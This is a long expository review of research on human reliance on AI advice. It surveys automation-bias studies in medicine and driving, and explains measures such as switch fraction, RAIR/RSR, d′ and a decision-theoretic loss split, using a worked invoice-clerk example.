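An AI's high average reliability justifies always accepting its output only if the AI judges better than people in every kind of case they can tell apart, and by enough to outweigh the harm from its mistakes. Many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected did not meet this condition. When people outperformed the AI on average, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46).

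Nobody could get that result by following the AI more or less often at random, because a random mixture of two people's answers always scores between the two, as the clerk's total always lies between 70 and 80. The people in these experiments must have been picking out the cases where the AI could help, or using its answer as a prompt to look again. In one experiment on identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. The hotel-review experiment used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. An instruction always to accept the AI's answer would have gained 4 points on the reviews and lost 17 on the birds, compared with what people and the AI scored together.

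Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an explanation that the experiments do not test: people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If this is right, accepting every AI answer is most attractive for the people who are least able to notice when an answer is wrong.

The right level of reliance on an AI can also differ from person to person. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models significantly improved the performance of less-experienced physicians but not of specialists. When the models' answers were biased, the benefit shrank markedly. If a hospital encouraged all its doctors to rely more on such a model, this would help the less-experienced ones only if the answers were good, and specialists would gain little either way.

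Accepting all of an AI's advice can be a mistake even when the system is very accurate, if wrong acceptances do much more harm than wrong rejections. The odds exceed c only if the AI is right in more than c/(1 + c) of its disagreements with the user. If a wrong acceptance does five times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the AI must be right in more than 83% of them, and if it does 99 times as much, in more than 99%. The AI's accuracy in these disagreements can be much lower than its overall accuracy. The invoice AI is right on 80% of all invoices but only 67% of the disputed ones, because the 80% includes 60 easy invoices that the clerk would have got right anyway.

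A firm can decide when its clerks should rely on an AI, so that they don't each have to judge its answers. A defender of uniform acceptance could object that choosing which answers to accept asks too much of users. At equal costs, Paul should indeed accept them all if the choice is his, because he can't tell which to reject. But if his firm's records show that the AI does badly with new suppliers, the firm can tell all its clerks to follow the AI on invoices from long-standing suppliers and decide the rest themselves. Paul would then do as well as Ruth without learning to judge the AI.

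Some evidence supports dividing the work like this. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better, relative to the stronger of the two alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In their 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and the average benefit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also call the 2026 result exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

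### Doctors given wrong advice

Averages over right and wrong AI answers don't show what happens to people when the AI is wrong, so researchers have deliberately given experts false advice. Dratsch and colleagues did this with radiologists in 2023, and Sánchez describes the design in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

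| Radiologists' experience | Right grades when the suggestion was right | Right grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists may have been less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones partly because the right ones helped them. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there were no unaided readings to compare. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the results. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often this happens in a clinic.

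Very experienced readers resisted the AI's errors better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI. In some of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. A false alarm may be easier to resist than a wrong grade, because the reader can look at the marked spot and see a normal vessel. But with only 30 readings in each group, the difference between the two studies could also be chance.

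It is harder to judge when to rely on a language model, because a doctor often can't check a proposed diagnosis without working through the case again. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

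Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those who received flawed ones in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors did not lower scores in the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course evidently did not protect these physicians fully, and whether it protected them at all is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

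People also tend to follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. They trained a classifier to tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually wrote what the physicians would have written anyway, and the comparison can't show what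 they would have done with a bad assessment.

### Lost checks and shared errors

The formula 70 + 10q assumes that the clerk judges every invoice herself before she sees the AI's answer. Someone who relies heavily on a system may stop doing this. If the clerk stops, she has no answers of her own to fall back on, even for the 8 unfamiliar invoices where she would have been right and the AI wrong, and she can't recover those answers by following the AI less.

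Eye-tracking research suggests that even partial help can have this effect. In a study that Sánchez describes, 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there, an error of omission like the one on the *Royal Majesty*. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

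Agreement with an AI can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. Some changed their confidence but not their grade, mainly because, they said, they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. Trainees who changed the grade itself sometimes had a much better reason, because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

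Relying on AI may also erode clinicians' skills. In a study reviewed by Sánchez, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres had introduced AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures during the three months before its introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall. Randomized trials have found that AI increases detection while it is in use, in one case from 40.4% to 54.8% of patients, so the loss of skill matters mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

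A person who stops checking an AI's answers also stops learning how reliable it is. A clerk who accepts every answer will discover a mistake only if somebody complains, so if the AI gets worse, her trust will stay the same. The plant operator had the opposite problem, since he switched off his pump controller and never saw it improve.

Even attentive users may miss a failure that appears only in aggregate. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and had no way to add them up. Many may have treated the alerts sceptically,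 but they had little chance of learning about the sepsis cases the model missed.

When people all rely on the same AI, their mistakes also become more alike. Suppose two clerks check each invoice separately, each misjudges 30 in every 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will misjudge only 9 of the 100, and they will disagree about another 42, which the firm can then examine more closely. If both always follow an AI that misjudges 20, each clerk makes fewer mistakes, but they make the same ones and never disagree, so the second check adds nothing. The harm is greater when many firms buy the same AI, because a fraudster who finds an invoice that it passes can send it to all of them.

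One such shared error came from a commercial algorithm that selected American patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues audited in a study summarized by Sánchez. The algorithm used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. Everyone who relied on it made this same mistake, whereas an individual doctor's mistakes would have varied from patient to patient. When the researchers replaced cost with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Industry estimates suggest that algorithms of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

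### A driver who looked down

Driver assistance works well most of the time, but mistakes can kill. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

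In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia joined the case on Tesla's side and asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

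The two sides disagree about why McGee relied on the car. The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that he was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Law360, 2026). They say that he trusted the system more than its abilities warranted and that Tesla is partly to blame. Tesla says that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect. Its appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026 (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

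The break-even condition explains why a good record was not enough to make it safe for McGee to look away. Watching the road takes a driver little effort, and failing to watch it can kill someone. If a death is a million times as bad as that effort, looking away is worthwhile only if the system fails in fewer than about one in a million of the moments when the driver looks away. A driver can use Autopilot for months without a mishap and still have far too little evidence that it is that reliable. Yet each uneventful trip may make him more comfortable looking away.

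The jury had to decide only who was responsible for this crash. One crash can't show whether drivers in general rely on Autopilot too much. To work that out, researchers would need to know how often drivers look away, how often the system fails when they do, and how many crashes it prevents.

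## How can one tell from behaviour whether reliance is calibrated?

To tell whether a person's reliance on an AI system is calibrated, researchers need to know which of its answers the person accepted and which of those were right. Most studies of trust in AI instead use questionnaires, which are easy to give out, but people's ratings are a poor guide to their behaviour.

### What trust questionnaires measure

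In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the trust questionnaire that AI researchers now use most, though they designed it for studies of automation. The questionnaire, which Peters and Visser discuss, has seven statements about trust (for instance, that a system is dependable) and five about distrust. People who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other, so the designers concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale.

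Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether trust and distrust in AI are separate attitudes or opposite ends of one scale. In an online experiment, 1,485 people observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. A single scale fitted their answers poorly, and the fit was acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate. Spain and colleagues had found the same split for older kinds of automation. Some of the split may come from the wording of the questionnaire, since people often answer negatively phrased statements alike, whatever the statements are about.

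The split matters because many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score. Suppose a clerk finds the invoice AI useful but watches it closely, so she rates every trust and distrust statement 6 out of 7. Her combined score is 4.3, close to the 4.0 of a clerk who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout, although the two will probably use the AI quite differently.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications, researchers alter the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few check whether the new version still measures the same thing, even though the name of a technology affects how people rate it.

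Validating a questionnaire in this way shows which attitudes it measures, but researchers must also measure behaviour to learn whether those attitudes predict it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict on whether it was true. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose to use the verdict or do more research, and at the end they filled in a trust questionnaire.

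The correlation between people's trust and how often they used the AI's verdicts was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed the AI. A company that knew only its employees' trust ratings could predict little about which of them follow the AI most.

Even 18% is uncertain. Warren and colleagues showed three groups of participants different kinds of explanation, and report that the correlation was negative within every group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Negative correlations within groups can produce a positive one overall, but only if the groups differ widely in both trust and reliance, and they found no significant difference in either. At least one of these figures is therefore probably wrong.

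Even a stronger correlation between trust and reliance would not show that reliance is calibrated. If people who trusted the AI more used more of both its right and its wrong verdicts, trust would predict reliance, but nobody would be better at telling which verdicts to use.

### Agreement and switching

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer is the same as the AI's. Researchers often report it with the switch fraction, which covers only the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI:

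switch fraction = disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements.

In the invoice example, Paul and Ruth both had a reliance level of 67%. Suppose Paul's manager now persuades him to trust the AI more, and he adopts its answer in 80% of his disagreements with it, still choosing which ones at random. Ruth continues to follow the AI for long-standing suppliers and ignore it for new ones.

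Paul now adopts the AI's answer on 24 of the 30 disputed invoices. He and the AI agreed on the other 70 from the start, so his agreement fraction is 94%. Ruth adopts 20 of the disputed answers, so hers is 90%. A firm that used agreement to judge how well its clerks worked with the AI would rank Paul first, but he gets about 78 invoices right and Ruth gets 86.

Most of Paul's 94% does not reflect reliance on the AI, because he would have given the same answer on those 70 invoices without it. The switch fraction leaves such cases out, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one.

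Researchers need to know the correct answers to tell good reliance from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts decisions into four kinds: following the AI when it is right, overriding it when it is wrong, following it when it is wrong (over-reliance), and overriding it when it is right (under-reliance). The first two are appropriate reliance. When there are only two possible answers, they always lead to a correct decision and the other two always lead to a wrong one, so the share of decisions that show appropriate reliance equals the share that are correct.

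Researchers usually express the two errors as rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. The invoice AI is wrong about 20 invoices. Paul accepts 18 of those answers, so his over-reliance rate is 90%. Ruth accepts 12, so hers is 60%.

Ruth's 60% is high for someone who chooses so well, mainly because 10 of her 12 errors are invoices that she had already misjudged in the same way as the AI. She changed her mind to a wrong answer only twice.

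In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in the text as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only cases where people changed a right first answer to a wrong one, and divides them by all initial disagreements. Paul made 8 such changes in 30 disagreements, so by this formula his over-reliance rate is 27%, compared with the 90% calculated earlier from the same behaviour. Rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula.

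### The person's first answer

To find out whether the AI changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions on their own, then saw each question again with an AI system's answer and could keep their own answer or change it.

Schemmer and colleagues had proposed two measures for experiments of this kind, and He and colleagues used both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right:

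RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the opposite cases:

RSR = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

In the invoice example, the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Paul adopts the AI's answer in 16 of these, so his RAIR is 80%. The clerk is right in the other 10, and Paul keeps his own answer in 2 of them, so his RSR is 20%. Ruth adopts the AI's answer in 18 of the 20 and keeps her own in 8 of the 10, so her RAIR is 90% and her RSR is 80%.

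| Measure | Paul | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 94% | 90% |
| Switch fraction (reliance level) | 80% | 67% |
| Over-reliance: wrong AI answers accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Under-reliance: right AI answers rejected | 5% | 2.5% |
| RAIR | 80% | 90% |
| RSR | 20% | 80% |
| Right decisions in disagreements | 60% | 87% |
| Right decisions overall | 78% | 86% |

RAIR and RSR have to be read together. A clerk who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never follows it has the reverse. Anyone who picks at random, adopting a share q of the disputed answers, has a RAIR of q and an RSR of 1 − q, which add up to 100%. Paul's scores added up to 100% before his manager spoke to him (67% and 33%), and they still do. A total above 100%, such as Ruth's 170%, means that the person adopts the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

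The share of disagreements with the AI in which a clerk decides correctly is less informative. A clerk who always follows the AI gets 67% of them right, compared with Paul's 60%, though neither tries to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This measure depends partly on how often the AI is right in disagreements, so a clerk could score higher just because the firm bought a better AI.

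RAIR and RSR are also calculated from very few decisions. He and colleagues gave participants questions in batches of six, and the AI got two questions in each batch wrong, so a participant's RSR for a batch depended on at most two answers. A participant whose initial answers to both were wrong had no RSR, because the formula divides zero by zero. Even Ruth's RSR of 80% comes from only 10 invoices, and the usual 95% confidence interval for 8 successes out of 10 runs from about 49% to 94%.

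RAIR and RSR both exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. This removes the overlap that inflates agreement, but it also hides one way an AI can do harm. For example, a clerk might be about to recheck an invoice and correct her mistake, but stop because the AI agrees with her.

### What asking for a first answer changes

People who have to answer before they see the AI's suggestion may behave differently from people who see it straight away. They have already worked through the problem, so they can compare the suggestion with their own answer, and they may not want to abandon an answer they have just given. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues used this procedure and two others to reduce over-reliance and found that such methods worked better than simple explanations.

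Measuring over-reliance by asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may therefore also reduce it. If so, people rely more on a chatbot or a navigation app, which usually gives its answer at once, than these experiments suggest. The study by He and colleagues didn't test this, since all its participants answered first.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the same task to a separate group without the AI. Comparing the groups shows how much the AI changes the average result, and on which questions, but not which individuals changed their answers because of it.

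The wording of the choice matters too. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, and several read the evidence, made up their own minds and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. After these changes, participants paid more attention to the AI. The new question measures reliance more directly, but someone who chooses "do more research" may think the AI is probably right and want to be sure.

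### The gap between trust and trustworthiness

Some researchers want to measure calibration while a person is using a system, so that the system can respond. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for this and tried it on tasks in hiring, finance and law. At each step, software estimates the user's trust, H, and the chatbot's trustworthiness, M, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates the signed gap:

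Δ = H − M.

The software classes the user as over-trusting if Δ is above a threshold τ, under-trusting if it is below −τ, and well calibrated if it is in between. The researchers used pilot tests to set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. A lower threshold detects smaller mismatches.

Unlike RAIR and RSR, the gap has a sign, which a designer can use to decide what to tell the user. Users with a positive gap saw a warning to check the output, and those with a negative gap saw a message that the system generally performs well. But the gap is only as accurate as the estimates of H and M. H depended mostly on whether the user accepted or rejected each response, with about 15% of the weight on the user's own ratings. For M, an observer noted faults and improvements in the chatbot's responses and judged how serious they were, using weights the researchers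 had chosen because they gave plausible results.

M also needed a starting value. Ding and colleagues set it at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. One participant in the legal tasks began with an estimated trust of 0.658, a gap of −0.267, so the software classed this person as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered anything. The same happened in all 15 sessions. A score on general exam questions is weak evidence of how well a chatbot can weigh a legal dispute, so the participants' caution may have been reasonable.

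Even with better estimates, a single gap for all invoices shows only whether a person relies too much or too little on average, not whether they rely on the right answers. If a clerk's reliance level is a rough stand-in for trust, and the AI's 67% accuracy in disagreements is a rough stand-in for its trustworthiness, Paul now has a gap of +0.13 and counts as over-trusting, which seems right. But before his manager spoke to him, his gap was zero, the same as Ruth's, even though he was choosing at random then too.

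Calculating the gap separately for each kind of invoice creates a different problem, because it can make the best available strategy look miscalibrated. Ruth follows the AI in every disagreement about a familiar supplier, where it is right 90% of the time, so her gap there is +0.10. She never follows it for new suppliers, where it is right 20% of the time, so her gap there is −0.20. These figures suggest that she trusts it too much for familiar suppliers and too little for new ones, but if all mistakes are equally bad and she knows only how long the firm has dealt with a supplier, she can't do better. If she followed the AI in only 90% of the familiar disagreements, chosen at random, her gap there would be zero, but she would get fewer invoices right.

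Comparing how often a person acts on an AI's answers with how often those answers are right does not show whether the person's trust is calibrated. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person with calibrated trust expects it to be right 90% of the time, but should still follow it every time. An estimate based mainly on how often users accept answers can therefore class them as over-trusting when they are acting sensibly. To measure this kind of calibration, a researcher has to ask people how likely they think the AI is to be right.

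### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory can separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. Researchers developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, where an operator may report more aircraft because he sees them better or because he has become more willing to report one when unsure.

For reliance, a disagreement in which the person adopts the AI's answer is a hit if the answer is right and a false alarm if it is wrong. The hit rate is RAIR, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus RSR. Paul's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 80%, while Ruth's are 90% and 20%.

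The theory assumes that when a person disagrees with the AI, they form an impression of how likely the AI is to be right. These impressions vary, but they tend to be stronger when the AI is right. They form two bell curves of the same width, one for cases where the AI is right and one for cases where it is wrong. The person adopts the AI's answer whenever the impression is above a threshold.

The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It measures discrimination, the ability to tell the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. Researchers calculate it as

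d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below its centre, and z(90%) is 1.28, because 90% of it lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre.

Paul's two rates are equal, so his d′ is 0. For Ruth, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84, so her d′ is about 2.1.

Increasing trust lowers a person's threshold for relying on the AI. When Paul's manager persuaded him to rely on the AI more, his hit rate and false-alarm rate both rose from 67% to 80%, and his d′ stayed at 0. If the same talk lowered Ruth's threshold by one standard deviation, her hit rate would rise to about 99% and her false-alarm rate to about 56%. She would agree with the AI 95% of the time instead of 90%, but she would make about 84 correct decisions instead of 86.

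Better discrimination raises d′. Suppose Paul learned enough about the AI's weaknesses to reach a d′ of 1 but still adopted 24 of the 30 disputed answers. About 18 of those 24 would be right, compared with 16 before, and he would get about 82 invoices right in all. His agreement and switch fractions would not change, so neither would show that he had learned anything.

Lowering the threshold for accepting the AI's advice can also be an improvement, if the AI's odds of being right are above the break-even point. Someone who rejects nearly everything may only need a lower threshold, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection analysis shows whether the threshold or that skill has changed, which a trust rating can't show.

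In the data from Warren and colleagues, participants used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0, well above Paul's and well below Ruth's. This estimate is rough because it pools 208 people who may have differed a great deal.

It may also overstate how well they could judge the AI. Warren and colleagues didn't ask for a first answer, so their figures include verdicts that people would have agreed with anyway. Counting all 100 invoices, Paul accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, which gives him a d′ of about 0.4 even though he can't tell when the AI is right. This happens because he knows something about invoices, so his own answers match the AI's more often when it is right. Participants in the fact-checking study could read the evidence behind each claim, and 64% of them opened all of it, so some of their apparent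 skill at judging the AI was probably skill at judging claims.

The method gives no usable d′ when a person adopts every right answer, because z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. This happens often when each person makes only a few decisions, and researchers usually correct for it by adding half a case to each count. The method also assumes bell curves, which are an idealization. Ruth knows only whether each invoice comes from a new supplier and has no finely graded impression of it. Her d′ of 2.1 fairly summarizes her two rates, but the prediction of what would happen if her threshold moved depends on the curves being the right shape.

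### What researchers have counted so far

Studies that use measures like these are still rare. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 on how people use AI advice. From 729 results, they selected 22 peer-reviewed studies that tested human participants and objectively measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance. They left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

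The 22 studies used three rival definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten used the "traditional" view, in which it is appropriate to follow the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, whatever the person thought beforehand. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' view, with its measures of relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). The other two used the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, who look at whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse.

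The definitions classify the same behaviour differently. For example, Ruth keeps her answer on the 10 invoices that she and the AI both misjudge. The traditional view counts these as 10 cases of over-reliance on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave them out because she and the AI agreed. The dominance view puts them in a separate category, "detrimental reliance".

Accuracy was still the most common measure, used in 16 of the studies. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance. A method that makes people reject more AI answers, right or wrong, will look successful in a study that measures only over-reliance, because nobody has counted the right answers they rejected.

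Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly people recruited online, and about half listed this as a limitation. Twenty also asked participants for a first answer, so if that step changes how people behave, it has affected nearly all of this evidence. Seven simulated the AI, which lets researchers decide when it will be wrong, but participants may see errors unlike those of a real system. Most studies measured reliance as if it were fixed, so they provide little evidence about whether people's choices improve as they get to know a system.

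### Answers that people can edit

Almost all these measures assume that a person either accepts or rejects an answer, and that the answer is either right or wrong. They need only a small adjustment for numerical estimates, where a person can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. If a clerk estimates a cost at $1,000, the AI estimates $2,000 and she settles on $1,600, she has moved 60% of the way. Researchers call this share the weight of advice.

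Reliance is harder to measure when the advice is text, because a person may keep one paragraph of a chatbot's plan, rewrite another and delete the rest. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measures reliance as the similarity between the AI's text and the person's final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants had asked for advice, 53% of their answers scored above 0.8, compared with 5% when they had declined it. Like the switch fraction, similarity shows how much of the advice people kept but not whether they should have kept it.

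Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's responses and measured how far these affected the final work of 77 people, who solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. Because the researchers know what the errors are, the method works for open-ended tasks, but it detects only over-reliance, so a participant who ignored the chatbot completely would get a perfect score.

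Liu and colleagues also argue that one can't tell from final answers whether people relied on the chatbot for good reasons or complied blindly, so they also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. People who kept more of the planted errors tended to skip reading the task at the start, copy whole sections and go back to the chatbot's response repeatedly. Those who kept fewer tended to read the task carefully and edit what they pasted. These are correlations in one experiment, and an expert who recognizes a good answer at a glance might also paste it whole.

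## Is the loss due to too much reliance or to misplaced reliance?

Since his manager's talk, Paul has adopted the AI's answer 80% of the time when he disagreed with it. He gets 78 invoices right and Ruth gets 86. He may be losing those eight because he follows the AI too often, or because he follows it on the wrong invoices. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman show how to divide such a loss between the two causes.

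### Bad luck and bad judgement

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting an AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues object to this definition because the person can't know at the time whether an answer is right.

Suppose Ruth disagrees with the AI about an invoice from a long-standing supplier but follows it anyway, and the AI is wrong. By the usual definition, she has over-relied. But the AI is right in 90% of such disagreements, so she made a good decision and was unlucky. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld call the usual definition "outcome-graded". They prefer a "strategy-graded" one, which depends on whether the AI or the person could be expected to do better.

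Grading by outcomes can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. Of the 24 disputed answers Paul adopts, 8 are wrong, and of the 6 he rejects, 4 are right. He accepts twice as many wrong answers as he rejects right ones, so he seems to rely on the AI too much. Yet he would get 80 invoices right by always following it, so he also seems to rely on it too little. Guo and colleagues point to the same conflict in published experiments. People working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but most of their losses came from accepting its wrong answers.

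Another objection is that outcome grading treats close calls and obvious mistakes alike. A clerk who overrules an AI that has a 51% chance of being right gives up almost no expected accuracy, while one who overrules an AI that has a 90% chance gives up a lot. If the AI happens to be right both times, both clerks get the same mark.

### The best score anyone could expect

Guo and colleagues compare real people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. She sees the person's answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case, and she knows how often each answer is right in similar cases. She picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. For the invoices, suppose that each right decision earns one point and that the only useful detail is whether the supplier is new.

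The rational baseline, R₀, is her score if she has to follow the same party every time. It is the better of the AI's score and the clerk's:

R₀ = max(80, 70) = 80.

The rational benchmark, R, is her score if she can choose case by case. She follows the AI for long-standing suppliers and the clerk for new ones, just as Ruth does:

R = 60 + 18 + 8 = 86.

The difference between them, Δ = R − R₀, is the most a person and an AI can gain by working together. Here it is 6 points.

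The rational decision-maker adopts the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 67%. Guo and colleagues say that a person over-relies if their reliance level is above 67% and under-relies if it is below. They apply these terms to a person's overall level of reliance, so accepting one wrong answer is not in itself over-reliance.

The last quantity, Rₘ, is the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. To find it, the rational decision-maker ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI is likely to do than the person. She then adopts the AI's answers from the top of the list until she has adopted as many as the person did. Paul adopts 24, so she takes all 20 from long-standing suppliers and has to take 4 from new ones. The AI is right in only 20% of disputes about new suppliers, so she can expect 0.8 right answers from those 4 and 4.8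 from the 6 where she keeps the clerk's answer:

Rₘ = 60 + 18 + 0.8 + 4.8 = 83.6.

### Splitting the loss

If B is the score the person actually gets, the two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ.

Reliance loss comes from adopting too many or too few of the AI's answers, and discrimination loss comes from adopting the wrong ones. Paul loses 2.4 points to over-reliance and 5.6 to poor discrimination. Divided by the 6 points that he and the AI could have gained together, these give a reliance loss of 0.40 and a discrimination loss of 0.93. The two add up to more than 1 because he lost 8 points in total, 2 more than the possible gain.

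The table gives the same calculation for Paul before his manager's talk, and for what would happen if he always followed the AI.

| Clerk | Reliance level | Score (B) | Best score at that level (Rₘ) | Points lost to reliance level | Points lost to poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul before the talk | 67% | 76.7 | 86 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Paul now | 80% | 78 | 83.6 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Paul if he always followed the AI | 100% | 80 | 80 | 6 | 0 |
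| Ruth | 67% | 86 | 86 | 0 | 0 |

Paul's discrimination loss falls to zero in the third row because he always follows the AI and so never has to choose when to rely on it. He has learned nothing about when the AI is right. A small discrimination loss therefore doesn't prove skill, and it is worth checking against d′, which is zero for Paul before and after the talk.

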